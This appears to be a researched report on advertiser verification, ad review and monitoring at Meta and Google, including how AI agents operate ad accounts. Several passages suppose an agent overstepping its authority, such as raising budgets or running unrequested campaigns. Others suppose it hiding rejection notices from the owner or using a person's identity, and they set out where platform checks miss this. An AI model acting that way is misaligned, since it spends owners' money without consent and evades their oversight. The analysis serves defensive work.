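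The payment trail had weakened too. When an advertiser pays an agency and the agency pays Meta, the bill leads to the agency, so an investigator has to rely on the agency's records to identify the advertiser. If the payment was in cryptocurrency, a bank may never have checked the customer.

Stone replied that Meta's policy forbids its Chinese partners from working with agencies abroad, and that its systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from these partners in 18 months. Lazarus adds that, without waiting for complaints, Meta detected and disabled more than 99% of the reseller accounts found to be breaking its fraud policies. That percentage excludes accounts whose violations nobody found.

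Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity work, suggested to Lazarus that platforms measure how often each agency's advertisers break the rules and drop the worst agencies. This would give agencies a reason to check their own customers. Under Meta's rules, developers must also keep each advertiser in a separate account unless an exception applies (Medina, 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*). Separate accounts make it easier to see which ads belong together, but someone still has to identify the advertiser.

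A hijacked account is a different problem because its records are all true. If a stranger takes over the candle shop's account, Meta sees the owner's verified name, her card and three years of paid bills. Consultants Meta hired to study the Chinese market found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread. Reuters reported that hackers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used her reputation to promote a crypto scheme. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. The hackers used ordinary posts, not ads, but a verified ad account would give a thief the same kind of credibility.

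The consultants also reported that advertisers were using AI to make false documents in case Meta asked for them. According to IBTimes UK, the identity company Onfido claims that attempts to defeat identity checks with deepfakes rose by about 3,000% in 2023. Onfido sells protection against such attempts, and a rise in attempts is little evidence of how many succeed. Still, a platform that accepts a photograph of a document as proof should expect it to become less reliable.

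### What the check can do about an AI agent

If the owner has told an agent to pause ads that don't sell, verification checks won't flag a problem, and they shouldn't, because the account and the card both belong to the owner.

The records look identical if the same agent raises her budget from $50 a day to $500 without permission. Meta could verify her again that afternoon and learn only that she is still the owner. A card limit may help slightly more. She normally spends about $1,500 a month on ads, so if she pays for them with a separate card limited to $2,000 a month, the agent can spend at the new rate for at most four days before the bank refuses further charges. A text message from the bank about each large payment could alert her sooner. The owner has to set up both measures, and neither would catch an agent that stayed within the budget and advertised a false discount.

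Verification matters most for an agent without an accountable owner. Such an agent could supply a name and a date of birth, but it has no passport, registered company or bank account. If the platform requires real proof of identity before the first ad runs, the agent has to use a person's identity, with or without that person's knowledge. It may find someone, but investigators would then have somebody to question, and that person might notice the request. Meta may never ask a small advertiser of ordinary goods for such proof.

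The agent could also use the account that the candle shop opened years ago and forgot. The owner's identity check would still be valid, and nobody would be reading the bills. An expired card might stop the spending, although banks can pass a customer's new card details to merchants automatically. Platforms could ask the owner to confirm her identity again when a long-dormant account starts spending. This would be a small burden on honest businesses, because few leave an account idle for years and then return.

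### Whether automation changes it

Campaign automation leaves the identity check largely unchanged. The owner has to prove the same things when Advantage+ picks the audience or an outside agent operates the account. Meta's creative tools also work without that proof. Advantage+ offered Horwitz ten new versions of his investment ad, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

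A single identity check now has to cover more than it used to. An owner who bought her own ads proved her identity and then made the decisions herself. Now she can prove it once in January and let an agent make thousands of changes by December, all under her verified name. Platforms can still use the check to identify who is responsible for the account, but it is becoming less useful for working out who made each decision.

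Verification may be more useful against large numbers of automated accounts. According to Help Net Security, the Commission found that Meta had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. Software can fill in a thousand sign-up forms for almost the same cost as one. If verifying each account cost $20, verifying a thousand would cost $20,000. The operator would also need documents from a thousand people or have to reuse a few people's documents, which a platform could notice.

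Under Zuckerberg's plan, the advertiser would also supply little besides a goal and a bank account. Anyone can copy another business's goal, so the bank account would be the main thing tying a campaign to a real person.

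## Reviewing ads before they run

A platform can check an ad against its rules even if it doesn't know who the advertiser is. These rules ban scams and illegal goods and restrict products such as alcohol.

### What the software checks

Google checks an ad's headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination (the page that opens when someone clicks). An ad that passes becomes "Eligible" and can run, and one that fails becomes "Disapproved" and can't appear anywhere. Most reviews finish within one business day.

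Google reviews paused ads in the same way as active ones. If an agent builds a campaign and leaves it paused, Google may have approved the ads by the time the candle shop's owner opens the account. She would see the status "Eligible", which means that the ads appear to follow Google's rules, but she could easily take it to mean that somebody at the shop wanted them. Editing an ad or an asset restarts the review. A budget is neither, so by Google's description an agent could raise the shop's daily budget from $50 to $500 without a new review.

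Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* describes models that also consider the age and behaviour of the account behind an ad, and patterns across campaigns. These signals could help catch an unauthorised agent whose ads are harmless but whose account is behaving strangely. But Google describes them as a way to find malicious advertisers, and an old account with a clean record presumably looks safer than a new one.

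Meta tells advertisers in more general terms that each ad goes through several levels of review. Calvyn's *To use Meta Ads, We going to know the ad review process*, an unsourced summary that may be out of date, lists images, video, text, targeting, placement and the landing page among the things Meta checks. If Meta still checks targeting, Advantage+ has reduced how much of it there is to review.

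### When a person looks

Google uses both AI systems and human evaluators in its reviews, according to Search Engine Land's *Google shares AI and human evaluating process for policy violations*, and the outcome can affect a single asset or a whole account. Meta has explained more about how it divides the work between software and people, although its explanations cover posts as well as ads. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's software may remove content that almost certainly breaks a rule and sends less certain cases to people. Meta ranks cases by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The reviewers' decisions help train the software.

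An ordinary candle ad would rank last on all three counts. If nobody authorised it, a human reviewer might find that out by phoning the shop, but a human will probably never review it.

Google may review an approved ad again if someone or something flags the ad, its destination or its account, according to its *List of ad policies*. Meta can also repeat a review after an ad has gone live, Social Media Today reported.

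Advertisers can appeal a rejection. On Google, they open the disapproved ad and either dispute the decision or say they have fixed the problem. Google can approve the ad once it confirms that the ad and its destination follow the rules. Google's *Submit a campaign for policy review* advises advertisers to remove ads they can't or won't fix, because repeated violations can lead to suspension. People play a larger part in Meta's appeals, but Meta has looked for ways to automate those too.

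A rejection can also warn the account's owner. If Google tells a candle seller that it has disapproved her ad for diet pills, she learns that something is wrong in her account. But if an agent manages the account, it might read the notice, rewrite the ad and appeal without telling her. Any business that uses an agent should therefore have these notices sent to a person as well.

### Language models as reviewers

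Google now uses Gemini, its family of AI models, to review ads. Google says these models understand an advertiser's intent better than its older systems, which relied on keywords. For example, a rule that flags the word "guaranteed" would catch both "guaranteed weekly income" and a candle "guaranteed to burn for sixty hours", while a language model can tell that only the first is an investment promise.

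The models are also fast. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a format in which its software combines an advertiser's headlines and descriptions. It could then block harmful ads as advertisers submitted them, and it planned to extend this to more formats in 2026. Meta has made a similar change. In August 2026 it said it had recently launched AI technology to detect and block bad ads at upload, according to Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

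Faster review helps honest advertisers, but it also leaves less time for anyone to notice a suspicious ad before it runs. When review took most of a day, the account's owner might check that evening and find an unfamiliar ad still awaiting approval, whereas with instant review the ad may already be running by then.

### What a count of blocked ads leaves out

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives the company's latest annual totals. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads, restricted another 4.8 billion and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. About 602 million of the blocked or removed ads, and four million of the suspended accounts, were connected to scams.

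Google blocked 63% more ads than in 2024 and suspended 36% fewer accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. Suspensions had tripled the year before, from 12.7 million to 39.2 million, PPC Land reported. Google attributes the latest fall to greater precision and says it made 80% fewer incorrect suspensions. It gives only the percentage, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes it made in either year.

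A high number of blocked ads can mean that review has improved or that scammers submitted more ads. The number also doesn't include ads that Google missed.

The same problem affects Google's best-known figure, that it stopped over 99% of bad ads before anyone saw them. One passage in the report gives this as a share of the ads Google blocked or removed, while another gives it as a share of all ads that broke the rules, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose Google blocks 99 bad ads before they run, removes one later, and misses another 100. It has blocked 99% of the bad ads it found, but only about half of all the bad ads.

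Google's breakdown by type of violation is also incomplete. Its 16 categories add up to about 5.3 billion ads, and one ad can appear in several categories, so at least three billion blocked ads have no stated reason.

Meta said in November 2025 that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year. Google's 602 million is larger, but it covers a full year and the two companies may count differently. We can't tell from these numbers which platform shows people more scams.

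### Planting bad ads to test the review

Outsiders can test whether a platform's review misses ads that break the rules by submitting some of their own. They schedule the ads for a later date and withdraw any approved ones before the public can see them.

Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), published on 25 August before the October elections, describes a test of this kind on Facebook. Amnesty submitted 15 ads in Portuguese from London, of which 14 contained election disinformation and one was neutral. One of the false ads told people not to vote and claimed the military would retake power if turnout fell below 50%, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Facebook falha em filtrar anúncio com desinformação eleitoral, diz ONG*.

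Facebook approved eight of the 14 false ads. It rejected the other six, along with the neutral one, because they concerned social issues, elections or politics and the account hadn't completed an identity check. It didn't reject any of them for being false. MetroToday's *Brasile, otto spot falsi superano i filtri* pointed out that nobody knows whether Facebook would have approved the rejected ads after the identity check.

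Meta objected that the sample was very small, that nobody saw the ads, and that its review has several layers, some of which operate after publication. The objection about size is fair, because even if Amnesty had picked its 14 ads at random from all election disinformation, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. But even a 30% approval rate would be a poor result for ads that told people not to vote.

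Most of the earlier tests come from Global Witness, a non-profit campaign group. These are the ones with clear totals, alongside Amnesty's.

| Test | Platform | False ads submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, Brazil, 2026 | Facebook | 14 | 8 |
| Global Witness, Ireland, 2024 | TikTok | 16 | 16 |
| Global Witness, Ireland, 2024 | YouTube | 16 | 2 |
| Global Witness, Ireland, 2024 | X | 16 | 0 |
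| Global Witness, Brazil, 2022 | Facebook | 10 | 10 |

A platform's ad review can work well in one country and badly in another. Global Witness reported that YouTube approved every ad in a test before India's 2024 election, but that YouTube and TikTok both stopped every ad in a British test later that year. In 2022, YouTube rejected every false ad about the US midterm elections while TikTok approved 90% of them, according to Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*. Good results in Britain or the United States are therefore weak evidence of how well review works elsewhere.

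Facebook's decisions weren't always consistent, even for a single ad. In the 2022 Brazilian test, Facebook rejected an ad that gave the wrong election date, then approved it six days later, although Global Witness hadn't changed the ad or appealed.

A planted ad may get through one stage of review and still fail at a later one. When Global Witness found in October 2024 that TikTok had approved disinformation before the US election, a TikTok spokesman told Fortune (2024) that four ads had wrongly passed the first stage of moderation but never ran. Researchers who withdraw their ads before they run can't rule out that a later stage would have stopped them. But Global Witness wrote its 2022 Brazilian ads in clear language without coded expressions to make them easy for Meta to catch, which real swindlers have no reason to do.

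### Bad ads that really ran

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters let his investment ads run, so his November 2025 test, though small, shows what happened after approval. In his account, which the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, the ads began changing from "In Review" to "Active" within 20 minutes. After four days, they had more than 100 clicks, and over three dozen people had contacted him.

Meta's software often shuts down a flagged ad immediately, as he confirmed in an early test. But the Chinese agency accounts he used were protected, and a flagged ad from a protected account keeps running until a person has reviewed it. According to internal documents, this review could take days or never happen, and the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

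A more serious failure involved ads that any reviewer should have found easy to reject. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 ads with such imagery on Facebook and Instagram that year. Together they reached over 29,000 people, or fewer than 100 each on average, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September and took down the rest after Tech Transparency Project shared its findings.

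Responding to an earlier report on about 50 of these ads, Meta said that most had reached few people and that many predated its new AI technology. Many may have, but the Tech Transparency Project's report of 8 September describes one that appeared that same month. Nobody outside Meta can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because only Meta knows how many similar ads it blocked. The cases do show that an ad can get through without looking respectable.

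### Meta's own estimates

In November 2025, Horwitz reported in Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. These ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year.

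The 15 billion figure is presumably a count of ad views, so one scam ad shown to a million people would add a million to it. It can't be compared with the 134 million pieces of scam content that Meta removed or the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked.

Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but he declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scams, or that people had stopped reporting them. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

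The documents also describe ads that looked dishonest but broke no rule. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% violated its policies. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from companies falsely claiming to be big technology firms. Staff also found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that the current policies wouldn't flag the account. Stone said Meta removed those ads for other reasons.

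### How sure should the platform be?

Meta's systems also estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if this estimate was at least 95%.

Suppose the systems flag 10,000 advertisers. They give 1,000 of them a 97% chance of being fraudulent, another 3,000 an 80% chance, and the remaining 6,000 a 40% chance. If these estimates are accurate, the number of fraudulent advertisers is:

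(1,000 × 97%) + (3,000 × 80%) + (6,000 × 40%) = 970 + 2,400 + 2,400 = 5,770

With a threshold of 95%, the platform bans only the first thousand. A threshold of 75% adds the next 3,000.

| Threshold for a ban | Fraudulent advertisers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Fraudulent advertisers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 970 | 30 | 4,800 |
| 75% | 3,370 | 630 | 2,400 |

The lower threshold catches 58% of the fraudulent advertisers instead of 17%, but 600 more honest businesses lose their accounts. A shop that gets most of its customers from Instagram could lose much of its holiday sales if it is wrongly banned in December.

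Whether 95% is too high depends on how bad each mistake is. If a ban is the only option, the platform should ban an advertiser when the expected harm of leaving it alone exceeds the expected harm of banning it:

chance of fraud × harm from a fraudster > chance of honesty × harm from a wrongful ban

When an advertiser has a 95% chance of being a fraudster, banning it and leaving it in business have the same expected harm if a wrongful ban is 19 times as harmful as leaving a fraudster in business. At 75%, the ratio is three. I find a ratio of 19 hard to defend when some fraudsters take people's savings, though a platform with many false alarms and a slow appeals process might have more reason for caution.

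A platform can also charge suspected fraudsters more instead of banning them, as Meta did with what the documents call "penalty bids". In the simplified auction from the candle campaign, the shop's ad scored 16 cents. A suspected fraudster who bids $10 and has a 2% chance of a sale would score 20 cents and win. If Meta cut his score by 30%, it would fall to 14 cents and he would lose. He could win again by bidding about $11.50, and Meta would then earn more from the scam than before.

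Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in tests, scam reports fell and Meta's ad revenue fell slightly. That suggests the penalty helped somewhat, but a scammer who makes enough profit on each victim can afford it. An identity check would be a better response to an advertiser with an 80% score, because an honest business can pass it and lose only a little time.

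The documents suggest that Meta also weighed its own losses. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk, so a team that kept to the limit could have removed at most 4% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

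Large advertisers also got more chances. According to one document, Meta had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it, while according to others, some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. Meta aimed to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026, so many of these ads would still run even if it met its targets.

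### More ads for each reviewer

Generative tools make it easy to submit many versions of an ad, and software can keep up with the volume much more easily than people can. Suppose a platform receives four million ads a day and sends 1% of them, or 40,000, to a team of 100 reviewers. Each reviewer has 400 ads to check in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds per ad. If the number of ads triples, the time falls to 24 seconds. To restore the 72 seconds, the platform could hire 200 more reviewers, or it could send the existing team only one ad in 300 and leave the rest to software.

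The burden of review may be smaller in practice, because many versions will be nearly identical. If 50 candle ads differ only in background colour, a platform can group them and have a person look at one. This works badly if a version that differs in substance ends up in the group, so someone has to decide how similar two ads must be before one review can cover both.

Software could also review every combination of headline and picture in Performance Max. But it would need data on how long each candle burns to catch the sixty-hour promise above a photograph of the smallest candle.

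Submitting many versions of an ad also gives a bad advertiser more chances. If review wrongly approves one bad ad in ten and treats each version independently, an advertiser who submits 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. But the advertiser will also collect about 18 rejections, a far stronger warning than any single ad gives. A platform that counts rejections by account can stop the whole account. If the platform waits for eight flags before acting, the first approved version might already have reached some victims.

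### Reviewing ads the platform wrote

Meta's and Google's tools now write some of the ads that the same companies review. One variant that Advantage+ suggested for Horwitz's investment ad promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", though he had no such system. Meta suggested that he authorise all the variants and let its software spend his money on whichever did best. He declined, partly because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rules against making false statements.

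Because he never submitted those variants, we don't know whether Meta's review would have stopped them, but it did approve the original ad. So one part of Meta's system offered to make a get-rich-quick ad more persuasive when another part should have rejected it.

The models that write and review ads can also share weaknesses. If a tool writes 1,000 ads with false claims, a reviewer that misses 10% of them lets 100 through. A reviewer that runs on a similar model, and so tends to accept the same false claims, might miss 40% and let 400 through. These numbers are invented. Neither company has said how closely its writing and reviewing models are related. The platform could test for this problem by having an independent reviewer check both its own generated ads and human-written ads, then comparing the results.

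The platform has one advantage when it writes the ad, because it can record its own changes. If the candle shop's owner uploads a photograph with no price and the finished ad offers 20% off, the platform can tell that the discount didn't come from her upload. It could refuse to run the ad until she confirms the offer.

### Ads that break no rule

Most of the scams that the Singapore police reported were plainly dishonest but broke no written rule. An unauthorised campaign for real candles at their real price follows both the wording and the intent of the rules, so Google would have to approve it.

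A false discount is a little easier to catch. Review covers the landing page as well as the ad, so software could detect that the ad offers 20% off while the shop's page shows the full price. It would still miss the false discount if the page said that customers could enter a code at checkout, because the software can't check which codes the shop accepts.

Stricter review wouldn't help much with this. If Google rejected every ad that seemed even slightly doubtful, it would block many honest campaigns before it blocked the unauthorised candle ad, which contains nothing suspicious. Using better language models for review has the same limit, because an ad's text and picture don't show who wanted it.

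The platform could, however, review ads against the owner's rules as well as its own. The candle shop might file a short statement that it never offers discounts and advertises only products in its catalogue. Software could compare each new ad with the statement and hold any that conflicted until the owner replied. Meta has begun testing uploads of brand guidelines, but uses them to guide the tools that make ads. Using such guidelines in review could also catch an agent that exceeds its authority, as long as the agent can't edit them. The check would miss an extra campaign for ordinary candles unless the owner had also written down how many campaigns she wanted.

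## Detecting a problem once the ads are running

An extra campaign for ordinary candles can pass ad review, but running it costs money, so the first sign the shop's owner could notice is probably a larger charge than usual.

### Spending limits and alerts

Meta's system may spend 150% to 200% of a daily budget in a single day, according to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025). With a $50 daily budget, the candle shop could pay up to $100 on a busy day, so an unauthorised campaign costing $20 a day might pass for normal variation. Weekly totals are a better check because busy and quiet days should partly cancel out.

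An account spending limit is firmer because it stops every campaign in a Meta ad account once their total cost reaches the limit. Suppose the owner sets a limit of $1,500 on the first of the month, and on the eleventh an agent raises the daily budget from $50 to $500. The shop has spent $500 by then, so the remaining $1,000 lasts about two days. She can't lose more than that $1,000, however long she takes to notice the change.

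This only works if the agent can't change the limit. Meta's *Ad Campaign Activities* (2019) lists separate log entries for updating, resetting and removing it, and removing it leaves the account with no cap. A limit the owner sets with her bank is safer, because nobody can lift it from inside the ad account.

Meta also limits how often an advertiser can change a budget. *Meta Ads MCP ban* (Bello, 2026) lists the caps as four changes an hour for an ad set's budget and ten a day for the account's spending limit. Bello's company sells software that connects AI tools to ad accounts. These caps do little to protect the advertiser's money, because an agent could raise a budget from $50 to $500 in one change, or to $800 within the hour by doubling it four times.

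Meta and Google both let advertisers create a rule that sends a message when spending passes a chosen amount. The candle shop's owner might choose $120 a day, which is above anything Meta should spend on a $50 budget and far below $500. If she chose $60, the rule would send alerts on many ordinary days and she would soon stop reading them. The message has to reach her and not just the agent, and she should make sure the agent can't edit the rule.

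An alert doesn't show an owner what caused the problem. In November 2025 advertisers told AdExchanger that Meta's system was using up their whole daily budget in the first hour of the day, often between one and two in the morning, on traffic that rarely led to sales. Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs and saw no further worrying trends. If an owner's budget disappears at 2 a.m., the cause could therefore be an intruder, her own agent or a fault at Meta.

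### Reading the change history

The change history can narrow this down. If nobody changed the budget before the money went, the platform's own software becomes the likelier explanation.

Meta's *Ad Account, Activities* (2021) lists about 100 types of event that the log can record. An agent that makes 200 changes a day would leave 1,400 entries a week, too many for an owner to read. The owner could filter the log for the few events that matter most: a higher budget, a removed spending limit, a new payment method, a new person on the account, and the first time a new ad runs. Software that requests the log gets only the past week by default, so a monthly check that doesn't set a longer period would miss about three weeks in four.

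In Search Engine Land's *Google Ads MCC hacked?*, Reva Minkoff, who runs a marketing agency, describes using such a log after an attack. At midnight on 5 January, intruders took over her agency's manager account, which gives access to its clients' accounts. They removed the staff's access, changed payment methods and launched campaigns in a few accounts. Google's change history recorded when they made each change, so the agency could reconstruct the attack and repair the damage.

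The intruders had been using an employee's login for months and had set up their own second step for signing in. The change history showed no sign of them before that night because they hadn't yet made any of the changes it records.

Minkoff's agency had only about $100 of unauthorised spending. The intruders also tried to charge half a million dollars to two clients' cards, but the card companies refused the charges and told the cardholders. A bank has much less reason to question a $500 ad charge on a candle shop's card. Another agency reported losing tens of thousands of dollars within 24 hours, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads MCC takeover attacks are rising* (2025), and some agencies waited days for Google's support staff to escalate their cases.

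### What the reports leave out

An unauthorised campaign normally has its own row in the platform's performance report, so an owner who knows her campaigns should be able to spot it. An unwanted ad inside a campaign she approved is harder to find, because Performance Max and Advantage+ mostly report combined results.

Google has made Performance Max easier to inspect since 2025. The owner can see results by channel, the searches that triggered her ads, and the performance of each headline and picture. But the report on the websites and videos where her ads appeared has shown only the number of views, not their cost. She might learn that an ad appeared 4,000 times on a children's games site, but not what she paid for those views.

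She can't see every version of the ad either. Google shows the leading combinations of headlines and pictures, so a false combination that few people saw may never appear in her report.

Meta's reports can split results by placement, region, age and gender. They are less helpful for finding out what people saw, as the clothing brand Snag Tights discovered in summer 2025. Its chief executive, Brie Read, said in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) that Meta's tools had altered the brand's ads without its knowledge. In February 2026, Snag Tights resorted to telling its customers on Facebook that any ad with a strange AI-generated look wasn't its own work.

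Meta's spokesperson Simone Levien replied that advertisers can opt out in their account settings and that Meta tests AI versions on a small share of ad views. The small share limits the harm but makes the altered ad harder to find. If the candle shop's campaign gets 20,000 views and Meta uses 1% of them for a test, 200 views show the altered version, and the owner is unlikely to see one of them.

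An owner may have to check for the problem more than once. Meghan Kelly, chief executive of the agency Formada Social, wrote on LinkedIn that AI features her agency had disabled came back on and made new unwanted ads, Marketing Brew reported. A useful report would list every ad version that ran and whether the owner, her agent or Meta's software made it. If an ad offered an invented discount, the owner could then tell whether it came from her agent or Meta's software.

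### How Google handles an intruder

Google has the most detailed public procedure for unauthorised activity. When it confirms a takeover, it suspends the account, removes the intruder and pauses only the campaigns that the intruder created or changed, according to Google's *What to do if your account is compromised*. It then emails a list of the changes to the people who were administrators before the attack. They can undo all the changes, keep them all or ask for further investigation. Google may also refund the unauthorised charges.

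This works well against a stranger, because Google can separate the stranger's changes from everyone else's. An agent that works through the owner's login has no separate identity to remove. If it raised her budget tenfold, she would have one kind of evidence Google asks for, a budget increase that doesn't fit how the account was managed before. But the procedure covers compromised accounts, and Google doesn't say whether a mistake by the owner's own agent would qualify for a refund.

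Google also requires a second administrator to approve some changes before they take effect. This multi-party approval covers adding a user, removing one and changing a user's role. Google sends the requests as notices inside the product, not by email, so an owner who has left the account to an agent may never see them. If nobody answers a request within 20 days, it fails and the change isn't made.

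Google's documentation is inconsistent about how this applies to software. Its help page exempts people who use the developer interface, but its developer guide describes approvals for all three kinds of change and a way for software to answer the requests. A business that relies on this check should test it with its own agent. It should also keep the second administrator's login away from that agent, so that the agent can't approve its own requests.

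The approval doesn't cover budgets or new campaigns, so it wouldn't stop the jump to $500. It also suits large companies better than small ones, because an account with only one administrator appears to have no way to complete the process (PPC Land, 2026). The candle shop probably has only one.

Since July 2026 Google has also required a passkey, a login tied to a person's device, for sensitive changes such as linking accounts. It extended the requirement to the sign-in for its developer interface on 5 August, according to PinMeTo's *Google Ads API pilots secure access for manager accounts* (2026), but software could still use credentials it already had. An agent connected in the spring could therefore keep running without a new check.

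A pilot listed on Google's *Ads Developer Blog* (2026) goes further by having Google block sensitive requests from any application the advertiser hasn't approved. This is close to the missing list of agents that may buy ads for a business, but so far Google offers it only by invitation and only for manager accounts.

### The accounts that closed in spring 2026

Meta's systems seem to have reacted to AI agents more harshly. In early 2026, before Meta launched its official connection, advertisers began reporting that it had closed their accounts after they connected an agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

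Jon Loomer's *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More*, probably written in March, cites Naman Bansal, who said on LinkedIn that he had lost 17 ad accounts, and Tomas Kliment, who told a similar story. Stacy Covitz's podcast episode *Beware of connecting your ad account with AI* mentions losses of 10, 15 and 17 accounts, though the 17 may well be Bansal's. In a widely shared Reddit post, a user called SurfaceLabs described a permanent ban after connecting Claude Code.

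Nobody has published a reliable total. Blend AI's *Will using MCP with my Meta Ads account get it suspended?* (2026) refers to dozens of advertisers but doesn't list them, and Blend AI sells a connection of its own.

It is also unclear how many banned advertisers got their accounts back. Loomer and Covitz both said that some had and others hadn't, but neither said which. Several vendors describe the bans as permanent. When Meta launched its official connection at the end of April, Loomer was still asking what had happened to the people Meta had banned (Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors, App Usage Drops, and More*).

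Meta has said little about why it banned the accounts. Its notice to advertisers, as both Blend AI and Bello quote it, said the account appeared to have been "created or used with an automation that doesn't follow our rules". The notice cited Meta's standards on account integrity but didn't name the tool or say what the automation had done wrong. According to Bello, Meta's help pages now say it is "unlikely that an account would be banned simply for using" the official server, but this applies to the new connection and doesn't explain the earlier bans. Digiday's *Meta opens its ad ecosystem to third-party AI tools*, the best source without a product to sell, reported in April that nobody had confirmed a link between Claude Code and the bans.

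### Explanations from people selling connections

Most of the detailed explanations come from companies that sell a supposedly safer way to connect. These explanations include Bello's, Blend AI's, GoMarble's *Will connecting AI tools to Meta ads get you banned in 2026?* (2026) and an article by Supermetrics.

| Vendor | What it blames | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Bello's Porter Metrics | Unreviewed apps, very fast changes, unlabelled AI ads and repeated retries after errors | A connection that is read-only by default and asks before making changes |
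| Blend AI | Direct access to Meta's API with many errors and no human approval | A connection with rate limits and human approval |
| GoMarble | Unsupervised agents sending bursts of faulty requests through the API | An agent that checks each request and asks before making changes |
| Supermetrics | Software that clicks around Ads Manager as if it were a person | Access through the official API |

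Each vendor blames something that its own product avoids, and their explanations conflict. Supermetrics attributes nearly all the reported bans to software controlling a browser, while GoMarble says every public case involved the API or an MCP server. The SurfaceLabs post supports GoMarble's explanation, since its author blamed Claude Code for "hammering the API too fast", but he was also guessing at how Meta's systems had reached their decision.

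Loomer, who doesn't sell such a connection, also offered a guess. He thought Meta probably hadn't intended the bans and had failed to allow for so many API requests.

Some of these advertisers might have lost their accounts anyway. In Mojo Dojo's *Meta Deployed AI and It Is Killing Our Agency*, an agency complained that Meta had repeatedly banned new employees' accounts between five minutes and ten hours after they uploaded identity documents. The complaint doesn't involve an AI agent. If 100,000 advertisers connected an agent that spring, and Meta wrongly banned one account in a thousand each month for unrelated reasons, a hundred of those advertisers would lose their accounts within a month, enough to produce several Reddit threads of complaints.

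The cause of the spring shutdowns is unproven. The notices cite automation, which makes pure coincidence less likely, but a recipient could have connected an agent and also done something else that Meta's systems flagged. Meta could settle the question by publishing the ban rates for accounts with and without a connected agent.

Meta has confirmed that an AI tool triggered a suspension in one later case, which involved an Instagram account and no ads. On 17 October 2026 it suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest group, for about 90 minutes. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bot-like bursts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. He apologised and called the suspension an error, having attributed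 it a day earlier to unusually heavy posting, sharing or commenting.

If Stone's second explanation is right, reading alone was enough to trigger a suspension in this case. This possibility weakens the popular advice, given by Bello, that read-only access is the best protection against a ban. Read-only access does still stop an agent from spending money.

### When machine speed becomes normal

GoMarble points out that a real advertiser doesn't update 200 audiences in five minutes. Rapid changes are therefore a useful warning sign, especially in a small account, where the owner might change three settings a month.

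Agents that Meta has approved can now work just as fast. The candle shop's account may be busy all night because its owner asked for a review of every ad. Meta also lets agents set up A/B tests through its server (Meta, 2026), so an honest account could suddenly fill with near-identical ads. If Meta keeps treating speed as suspicious, it will suspend honest customers for using the connection it offered them, but if it stops, an unauthorised agent can work at the same speed without standing out.

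Rapid changes to ads have never been proof of a problem. Large agencies have used software to make thousands of changes through Meta's API for years, and Meta had to tolerate that. A small business such as a candle shop can now operate the same way, so the size of a business no longer helps much in deciding what activity is normal.

The best reply to this argument is that software using an official connection has to sign in, so Meta can log which application made each change. That record is more useful than speed, and it lets Meta apply different standards to known and unknown applications.

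In the earlier example of night-time edits, the rule flagged five hijacked accounts along with about 4,000 honest ones. Suppose all but 60 of the honest accounts are active at night because of an officially connected agent, and three of the five intruders use something else. If the platform applies the rule only to activity from outside official connections, it flags 63 accounts, three of them hijacked. That is one in 21, as good as before the agents arrived.

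But the platform no longer flags the other two intruders, because they came through the official connection. Signing in identifies the software and the account, but not what the owner asked for, so someone using a stolen login or an agent that has misunderstood its instructions can look legitimate.

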